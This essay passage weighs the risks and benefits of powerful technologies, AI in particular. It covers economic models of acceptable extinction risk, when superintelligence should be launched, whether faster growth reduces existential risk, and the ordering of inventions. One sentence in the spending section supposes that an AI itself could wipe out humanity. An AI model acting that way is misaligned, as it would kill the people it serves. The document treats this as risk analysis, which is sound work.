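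The essay's point about incentives still holds after these corrections. Bostrom writes that under effective global governance the problem of a safe first strike becomes "trivial", because the authority could forbid such a strike. But a government with the power to prevent a disaster may not use it. Most countries could end wasteful farm subsidies, but few do, because the people who receive them are well organized. A world government would face similar pressures and have no competitor to expose its failures.

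The two sides are closer in practice than this dispute suggests. The essay accepts that agreements and monitoring have helped restrain nuclear weapons, and that modest international oversight of the most dangerous technologies could do some good. Bostrom would also start with limited steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key equipment, but he warns that these protect against only some black balls. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should try to protect against the rest.

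### Can protection keep pace?

Surveillance is only one possible defence against a dangerous invention. *Enlightenment Values* suggests that every black ball probably has at least one "antidote", a technology that makes it harmless. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from an engineered disease without anyone watching the population. Even inventions not directly related to the danger can help by making societies rich enough to afford more safety.

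A vaccine has to reach almost everyone, while an attacker may need to use a new weapon only once. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year and distributing the vaccine takes five years, there is about a 41% chance of an attack before distribution is finished, even if scientists discovered the weapon and the vaccine on the same day. A defence that costs far more than the attack may never reach poor countries. Some weapons may have no good defence at all, and Bostrom thinks nuclear explosives might be an example.

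Governments have begun to pay for protection. According to *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's tasks are to speed up the development of medicines and vaccines and to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The research organization RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough, and recommends combining restricted access, ingredient screening, misuse detection, and deterrence. If each of three independent safeguards stopped 90% of attempts, only one in a thousand would get through. Real safeguards are less independent, since an attacker skilled enough to evade one may be able to evade others.

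### A fragile world

David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis holds that complexity and fragility may matter more than any single invention. A modern city depends on electricity, fuel, communications and food deliveries, and each of these depends on the others. Suppose society relies on 100 essential systems, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is about a 10% chance of at least one. How much a failure matters depends on whether the remaining systems can keep working. As systems become more closely connected, a failure that would once have stayed local can spread.

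This danger can arise without an attacker or a black ball. Surveillance would do little to reduce it, and a single worldwide system of control might add to it. Spare capacity, food stocks and local backups would help more. They would also help against deliberate attacks, so they are worth having whichever hypothesis is closer to the truth.

Bostrom could reply that his hypothesis already covers fragility. He defines technology very broadly, and a long collapse of the world economy would meet his threshold. Fragility can also look like a Type-2b vulnerability, if each company saves money by cutting its reserves and together they leave the economy unable to absorb a shock. The two ideas should still be kept separate because they call for different remedies. A regulator who looks only for black balls could approve many harmless inventions without noticing that society had become unable to function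 without them.

### What this means for one technology

The hypothesis is about all future inventions, so it gives only a starting point for judging any one of them. Suppose an official expects one black ball in every thousand major inventions. Without further evidence, the chance that a particular invention is a black ball is 0.1%. This is far below 9.1%, the break-even risk in the original worked example, where disaster was worth 0, so the official would build. A colleague who expects twice as many black balls would start from 0.2% and would also build.

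Evidence about the technology itself can change the decision. Suppose it would make a deadly weapon much cheaper, and that this warning sign is 100 times as common among black balls as among other inventions. The odds that the technology is a black ball then rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9.1%, which makes building and not building about equally good.

If disaster is worth minus a million, the break-even risk is only about 0.001%, and an official using the starting figure of 0.1% would forbid every major invention, which would amount to the general halt that Bostrom rejects. An official who values the future this highly has to count what would be lost by never building, as well as what a disaster would destroy.

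Bostrom's types also suggest ways to build a technology more safely. If the main danger is misuse by individuals, the official can ask whether people could get the benefits without owning the technology. Bostrom proposes this for machines that make DNA to order. Governments could leave the work to a few closely monitored companies, which would fill researchers' orders, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. If the danger is an arms race between governments, restricting private buyers would achieve little, and an agreement between the rivals would matter more.

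## How much risk and delay can large benefits justify?

Besides estimating a technology's dangers, an official has to judge how much risk its benefits would justify and whether waiting for a safer version would do more harm than good. Recent analyses of advanced AI estimate both. Their figures for the highest acceptable chance of extinction range from about 2% to 97%, mainly because the analysts count different benefits. Extra wealth is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life keep more of their value, so counting longer lives as a benefit can justify more risk.

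### Faster growth

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. In his simplest model, each year of using it also brings a fixed chance, δ, of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the extra danger, and stop when

v(c) = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans' spending on safety implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the AI is worth using until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

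How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Jones uses the same kind of utility function as Weitzman, in which a coefficient η measures risk aversion. When η is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. When η is 2, utility has an upper limit, and a 57% increase is enough.

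| η | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all under any of these values of η. With log utility, this one-percentage-point increase reduces the time society should use the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration, and nobody knows the true value.

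People with different incomes would also choose differently. When η is 2 and δ is 2%, someone with average American consumption would refuse to use the AI. By the same formula, someone with half that consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption, so they would want to use the AI for about five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction. Everyone would face the same risk, so society cannot give each person the level they prefer.

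### A one-time risk

Jones's second model is closer to the decision in the worked example. Society either adopts the AI or does without it, and adoption carries a single immediate risk of extinction. The break-even risk is

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

This has the same form as 1 − 100/110 in the worked example. Under Jones's assumptions, when η is 2, the future without AI is worth about 325 years of present consumption per person. Growth of 10% a year raises that to about 341.7, so the break-even risk is 4.9%. Because utility is bounded, even infinite consumption would raise it only to 350, for a break-even risk of 7.1%.

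| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With log utility, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists often assume utility has more curvature. Under that assumption, his model justifies a risk of a few per cent at most if the only benefit is higher consumption.

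Longer life changes the answer because, like avoiding extinction, it gives people more years to live. In the model, cutting mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People who already have most of what money can buy could still value a second century of life highly. The last column of the table therefore depends much less on η than the other columns do.

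The model only compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that safety research might make a delay worthwhile. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by adding the option of pausing for such research. He also allows for economic growth without AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people who will get richer anyway have less to gain from AI.

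### Spending to reduce the risk

A society can also pay to make the technology safer. A follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policy-makers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year.

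These sums assume that the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a fifth, the same reasoning would justify spending about 1% of GDP a year. Jones finds that spending at least 1% is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

Gilson (2026) describes the two disasters Jones has in mind. Someone could use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, such as an engineered virus, or the AI itself could wipe out humanity. Spending on controlling the AI's behaviour would not necessarily prevent misuse, so the return on safety spending depends partly on which danger is greater.

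### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is mainly about longer life. He compares the decision to one faced by a patient with advanced heart disease, who can expect to live only a few months without an operation. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

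For Bostrom, humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might develop treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

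(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is therefore about 97%. It is much lower if the gain is modest, and higher if life also gets better:

| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% |

The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 40 expected years count as about 18, and 1,400 count as about 33. The break-even risk then falls to 44% under Bostrom's formula for discounted life, if life gets longer but no better.

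The sum also leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept that. A gamble in which everyone faces the same odds is easier to defend, but a higher average is not enough to justify an action.

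### A simple rule for timing

The options considered so far are to launch immediately or never. Waiting may be better than either if safety research is making the technology less dangerous. Suppose the background risk is m a year until launch and disappears after a successful launch. The transition risk is p, and safety research reduces it at a rate of r a year.

The chance of surviving until time t and then launching successfully is

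e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

A short wait lowers the transition risk at a rate of rp. It also exposes people to the background risk, which costs them m(1 − p), because they may die before a launch that would have succeeded. The gain and the cost are equal when rp = m(1 − p), which gives

p = m/(m + r)

People should wait until the transition risk falls to this level, then launch. If the starting risk is p₀, the wait is (1/r) × ln[p₀(m + r)/m] years. The table uses a starting risk of 30% and a continuous rate r of 10%, so the risk falls by about 9.5% of its current value each year.

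| Yearly background risk | Launch when transition risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 34 years |
| 1% | 9.1% | 12 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | 4 years |

Bostrom credits Binder with an earlier model, from 2021, that weighs accumulated background risk against transition risk in this way. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the chance of a successful launch is growing at the same percentage rate as background risk is reducing the chance of surviving until then.

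The rule ignores the value of life before launch. This matters little if success brings 1,400 years of life. For people with 40 years left, Bostrom's fuller formula then gives a launch risk of 19.4% and a wait of 4.3 years, almost the same as the last row of the table. But if success would raise life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, people have less reason to risk the years they already expect, so the launch risk falls to 6.7% and the wait grows to 15 years.

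### Safety progress, discounting and quality of life

In Bostrom's basic timing model, people value all years of life equally. The table gives the wait, in years, that his formula produces for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
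| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

A long wait is unnecessary when safety progress is very fast and often pointless when it is very slow. If the risk starts at 50% and progress cuts it by 1% a year, launching at once is best under the formula, because after a decade the risk would still be about 45% and more than a fifth of the people waiting would have died. Waiting longest makes sense when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still useful. If the risk is above 97% and never falls, it is best not to launch at all.

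Other assumptions change these waits in ways that are harder to guess. Take a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion about length of life | 8.4 years | 21% |

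Discounting lengthens the wait here because it reduces the value of distant centuries. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people also want the improvement sooner. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the wait at a 3% discount rate would still be about 3.6 years, because people would want to improve their chances of reaching it.

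Bostrom assumes little risk aversion. He uses a coefficient of 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life, while Jones's cautious cases use 2 or 3 for consumption. Bostrom's choice is not a mistake, because the two coefficients measure different things. However, the studies concern ordinary lifespans, and there is no direct evidence of how people would value a thousand extra years.

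### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before a superintelligent system is possible, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have a system that could be deployed, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. From that point, Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

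In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year at first, then at 25%, then at 5% or 10%, and finally at 2%. Suppose it is 20% when the system is ready. Three months at the fastest rate would reduce it to about 15%, and a year at the next rate would reduce it by almost four more percentage points, to about 11%. At a mortality of 2.5% a year, waiting that year would lower a person's chance of living to benefit by a little over two points, so the wait is worthwhile. Another year at a rate of 5% would reduce the risk by only about half a point, while the loss from mortality would be about the same as before. In this example, people who expect a very long life after success should pause for about 15 months.

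Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly, then being ready to pause before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some of his scenarios, even speeding up the early work is worthwhile, because it brings researchers sooner to the stage where safety research is most productive. This conclusion depends on his guess about when safety progress will be fastest. If researchers need years to develop the basic theory, or if a finished system is too dangerous to test safely, arriving sooner leaves them less time for the safety work they need to do. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

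### Who would prefer to wait?

People with different life expectancies should choose different launch dates if they care only about their own survival. Under Bostrom's basic formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should wait about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 should wait almost 13 years. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose from a failure and more to gain from success.

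Some moral views give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that these views favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would benefit most. An opposing view is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so it is more important to protect the young. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable now because it often brings illness and loneliness, which the technology might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This shows that many very old people value their lives highly, but the researchers did not ask the patients whether they would put other people's lives at risk.

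### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom's calculations are person-affecting. An impersonal view also counts people who may never exist. On that view, a death before launch is still a loss, but humanity's future can continue, so the relevant background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe rather than each person's chance of dying. In the simple timing rule, changing the background risk from 2.5% to 0.1% a year lengthens the wait from 4 years to 34.

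Bostrom made a well-known case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). His new paper summarizes the argument that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce existential risk. Suppose humanity's future could last a billion years, with each year equally good. A delay of 10 million years would then lose 1% of that future's value, so it would be worth accepting to reduce existential risk by slightly more than one percentage point, assuming the delay adds no other danger. But with a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly not survive for 10 million years, so practical delays are far shorter.

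Counting future people does not always reduce the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and η at 2, valuing the future more lowers the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect mortality. If AI also halves mortality, the break-even risk rises to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and the future with AI becomes about 11 times as valuable. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the population. Someone who adds up everyone's well-being would then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But in both cases people must accept the risk now or give up the longer lives forever. If they could get the same benefits later at a lower risk, the argument for patience would apply again.

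Governments are unlikely to do everything the impersonal view implies. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that a prominent argument for protecting the long-term future would require reducing existential risk even if it meant extreme sacrifices by people now alive, a policy democratic governments cannot adopt. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's follow-up supports this argument, since his estimates leave out future generations.

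### Criticism of Bostrom's assumptions

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He accepts that a successful superintelligence could greatly extend life, but objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only existing people and considers little except the length and quality of their lives. Bostrom states these limits openly and denies that his models by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this denial lets Bostrom disown advice that politicians may still take literally.

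The objection about preferences is strong even if only existing people count, because many of them care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren's sake and the young want a faster launch for their grandparents' sake. But this leaves out concern for people not yet born. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and some seriously ill people would probably accept that trade.

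Even a limited concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. If the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic formula is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy to protect future generations, they could wait 19.6 years, when the risk would be about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly near the best date, so this modest sacrifice can remove about two-thirds of the risk.

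Advances in ordinary medicine would also lower the risk worth taking and lengthen the delay worth accepting. If treatments developed without superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to 700, the break-even risk in the go/no-go model would fall from 97% to 50%. In the simple timing rule, a 90% fall in mortality would extend the wait from 4 years to about 25. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer delay, and that less powerful AI might help to find them. He also points out that a reliable prospect of longer life would make delay less harmful even before the treatments arrived.

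But he treats this possibility as a variation and does not estimate its probability. This gap is important because the surgery comparison depends on there being no good alternative treatment. His results suggest that the effect could be limited. When he assumes a sudden fall in mortality once superintelligence is possible, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically longer at a 3% discount rate. At 1.5%, they can become much longer if the technology is still very dangerous.

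Both Bostrom and Jones also assume that the worst result of a failed launch is death. A system might instead leave people alive in terrible conditions. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the break-even risk in Bostrom's simplest calculation would fall from 97% to 88%. If half of all failures did, it would fall to about 65%.

### Imposing the risk on people who have not agreed

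*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström acknowledges that curing diseases is worth far more than saving five minutes, so the comparison understates what AI companies offer. He also points out that the driver, unlike the companies, asks the passengers first.

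The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new system, because repeated risks add up. If every release had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the total risk would pass 50% after 35 releases.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation, but this standard is difficult to apply to a whole society. One person could block any large project if everyone had a veto, while majority rule would expose the minority to a danger they had not agreed to. Sven Ove Hansson argues that majority approval should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström accepts that medical consent is the wrong model. He asks for democratic approval by well-informed voters and, in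 his later criticism of Bostrom, for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker replies that people impose risks on each other every day by driving or by passing on the flu. This is a good objection to an absolute ban on imposing risk, but a much weaker defense of a launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone. The risk from each car journey is tiny, most people benefit from roads, and laws limit how dangerously anyone may drive.

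Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. If a majority voted to wait ten years, some people who wanted to take the risk would die of diseases that the technology might have cured. Those who object to a launch have the stronger claim only if causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, which not everyone accepts. The comparison with surgery does not settle whether to launch, because each patient can refuse an operation, whereas a launch would expose everyone to the risk.

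## Does faster progress make the world safer?

Some economists think concern for human survival is usually a reason to speed up technological progress, because people waiting for a safer version of one technology stay exposed to the dangers of everything already invented. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the most careful case for this view in *Existential Risk and Growth*, building on a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner. They accept that new technology can be dangerous, but argue that a society on its way to safety should try to get there sooner.

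### Passing through danger quickly

The first model contains only background risk, called state risk. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depends on the level technology has reached, and the world passes through each level once. The cumulative risk, X, is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X).

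Suppose the world would normally spend 50 years at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, then 50 years at a level with a 0.3% yearly risk, and then be safe. The table gives the chance of catastrophe by different dates.

| Path | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 4.9% | 18% | 18% |
| Twice as fast | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Stop at the first level | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |

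Doubling the speed of progress cuts the total risk by about half, because the world leaves the more dangerous level sooner. It also reaches that level sooner, so doubling the speed looks like a mistake for the first 50 years. Stopping is no more dangerous than going fast for the first century, but much more dangerous after that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in slides for a 2025 talk that people who care mainly about the next few decades may therefore have more reason to slow down than people who care about the distant future.

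The argument requires that the yearly risk eventually fall towards zero, and fast enough for the total to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress does not change that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might drop, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the shock were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

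Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for a dangerous period that humanity might outlast. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert that we live in one without defending the claim. Technology seems to have raised the risk so far, so anyone who makes the claim has to explain why that trend would reverse.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that safety is a luxury. In their second model, society can consume everything it produces or give up part of it for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for things like pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep,

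yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Better technology raises the risk, and giving up consumption lowers it. In the simulation, the risk is proportional to the level of technology (α = 1) and to the square of x, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume (β = 2). If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves. The better technology doubles the risk and the lower x multiplies it by a quarter, so the risk falls by half overall.

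A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption is worth a lot to it. As in Jones's models, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more as people get richer. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to give up some consumption for safety, and the yearly risk, which had been rising, starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, which describes a similar rise and fall in pollution.

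Their simulation starts in 1949 and puts the yearly risk at about 0.1% today. The risk rises until about 2049 and then declines, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. In the long run technology grows by 2% a year but consumption by only 0.8%, because people spend more and more of the gains on safety. The planner who makes these choices discounts the future by 2% a year, so the result does not require unusual concern for later generations.

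Faster growth helps by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. It also makes survival more valuable, because people expect a richer future, and this can justify stricter safety policy before the growth arrives.

In this example, a sudden leap equal to ten years of progress has a fairly small benefit, raising the chance of survival from about 65% to 65.7%. If the leap carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good.

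### When the result fails

The most important condition concerns η, the measure of risk aversion in Jones's and Weitzman's models, which is 1.5 in the simulation. Society weighs the value of consuming slightly more against the harm from slightly more risk. When η is above 1, the value of extra consumption shrinks towards zero while the value of the future levels off, so people accept less and less risk. When η is below 1, both values grow together and the yearly risk settles at a constant level, which makes catastrophe certain in the end. When η is exactly 1, the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit.

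Economists commonly use values above 1, so this condition is plausible. But β must also exceed α, which means spending the gains from new technology on safety has to reduce the risk. Nobody has measured either number for existential catastrophes. In his original version, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

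Safety policy also has to respond to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy improves with time alone, however fast technology advances. The yearly risk is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, that chance is zero. Something similar could happen if regulators need a certain number of years to understand an industry and faster growth does not shorten that time.

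Governments may respond badly even when they have the money. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on weapons and dangerous technology however rich they become. The objection is serious because the model has a single planner who bears all the harm from a disaster. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this figure leaves out regulation and work on smaller disasters. Low spending also fits their simulation, in which paying for safety is not yet worthwhile. But Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit estimates suggest that governments should already be spending far more.

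*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a different failure, in an economy run by very advanced AI. If developers fixed the AI's goals before anyone realized that growth was increasing the danger, the AI might underestimate the risk and fail to pay for protection, however rich the economy became.

### When each invention brings its own risk

The argument that faster progress makes the world safer is weakest when the danger comes from introducing new technologies. If each remaining invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing them faster does not change the total risk. Only stopping before the last one reduces it. Jones's models of AI have this form.

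The chance of disaster per invention may also depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly transition risk as rising in proportion to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed multiplies the total transition risk by 2^(ζ − 1). Total risk falls by about 30% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. A value above 1 seems likely where researchers need time to study one invention before starting the next.

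With an ideal safety policy, faster progress can reduce transition risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because it motivates more protection. This result depends partly on protection that covers several dangers at once. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases can guard against accidents at two laboratories for the price of one, though each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model exaggerates this advantage, and that faster progress would probably not reduce the risk in other plausible models.

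Real progress involves both kinds of danger. Suppose that at today's speed the remaining inventions would bring 10 percentage points of background risk and 5 of transition risk, and that ζ is 2. Going twice as fast would halve the background risk and double the transition risk. The table compares this case with one where the two starting figures are reversed. The totals are sums of the two risks, which is accurate enough here.

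| Speed compared with today | 10 points background, 5 transition | 5 points background, 10 transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.7 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 1.4 | 14.1 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

The safest speed is about 40% faster than today's in the first world and about 30% slower in the second. In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That counts against permanent stagnation, but it does not mean progress is too slow now.

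*Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, draws a stronger lesson, claiming that when danger already exists, slowing down usually makes the collapse of civilization more likely. But it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as writing that faster growth increases transition risk when the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The newsletter dismisses such cases as extremely narrow without showing that they are.

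In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) asks what people would gain from reaching every stage of progress a year earlier. If humanity lasts until something external ends it, such as the Sun burning out, they gain an extra year at the most advanced stage. If reaching some stage of progress ends humanity, the end also comes a year earlier, and they lose a year of life at today's standard. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. He thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether general acceleration is good.

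### The case for permission by default

Other arguments for speed come from experience with ordinary technologies. The philosopher Max More wrote the "proactionary principle" after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to enhance human life. The version in *Proactionary principle* calls freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Under the principle, anyone who proposes a restriction should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities the restriction would destroy, and keep it in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. More (2006) complains that the precautionary principle is biased against human inventions, and he would treat natural and technological risks alike. Econlib (2007) quotes his rule that known threats to health should take priority over hypothetical ones.

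In *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer argues that experiments with new technologies should generally be allowed by default, and that people can deal with any problems later (quoted in the 2016 blog post *For God has not given us a spirit of fear*). He predicts that making precaution the default would bring higher prices, worse products and slower growth.

The best argument for this default is that people discover many harms and benefits only through use. A regulator who demands answers beforehand may prevent the experience that would supply them. Caution also has victims who are hard to see, because a patient who dies for lack of a drug nobody developed never knows what was missing. The Technium, Kevin Kelly's blog, similarly argues that keeping things as they are has drawbacks that may appear only over time.

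After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel, and electricity became more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that people used less energy as a result, and that at least 1,280 more of them died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. It concludes that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. The figure is a statistical estimate, and some inspections were clearly sensible after the accident, so not all of these deaths resulted from excessive caution. But the study is good evidence that a precaution can do more harm than the event that prompted it.

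In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created. He blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, and he holds people who delay AI responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Vaccines and modern farming, which saved huge numbers of people, give his optimism some support.

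One of the main ways growth reduces risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is by bringing about severe regulation sooner, so the model does not support opposition to strict regulation. They suggest that some opponents of heavy AI regulation, including Andreessen, may think society should never give up much consumption for safety, and say their paper gives no reason to believe this.

### Errors people can survive

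Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. In the worked example, not building was worth 100 and success was worth 110. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of failing. If a failure is worth 90, because engineers can repair the damage and try again, building has an expected utility of 108. If a failure is worth 0 and prevents further attempts, the same 10% chance reduces the expected utility of building to 99, which is worse than not building.

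Permission by default is a good rule for a new phone application or a better battery, where failures are usually limited and people can withdraw the product, but a bad one for a virus that spreads before anyone notices the accident. Many technologies lie between these extremes, and officials can often make them safer with small trials or sealed laboratories.

More partly accounts for this in *The Proactionary Principle*, which puts irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones. But it also puts immediate threats ahead of distant ones, and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. These priorities conflict for a technology with a small, poorly understood chance of permanent disaster. If officials instead follow his instruction to consider both the probability and the size of the harm, they are close to maximizing expected utility again, and a large enough possible loss can justify a very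 strict rule.

### Choosing which inventions come first

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, every technology speeds up together, but governments and investors can often support some kinds of research more than others. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, a policy he called differential technological development. The order matters even if every invention will arrive eventually, because people are exposed to a danger until the protection against it arrives.

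Suppose a cheap way to make a deadly virus will arrive in 10 years and a reliable defence in 20, with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year in between.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 20 | 18% |
| All research half as fast | Year 20 | Year 40 | 33% |
| All research twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 10% |
| Only the defence faster | Year 10 | Year 12 | 4% |
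| Only the danger slower | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0% |

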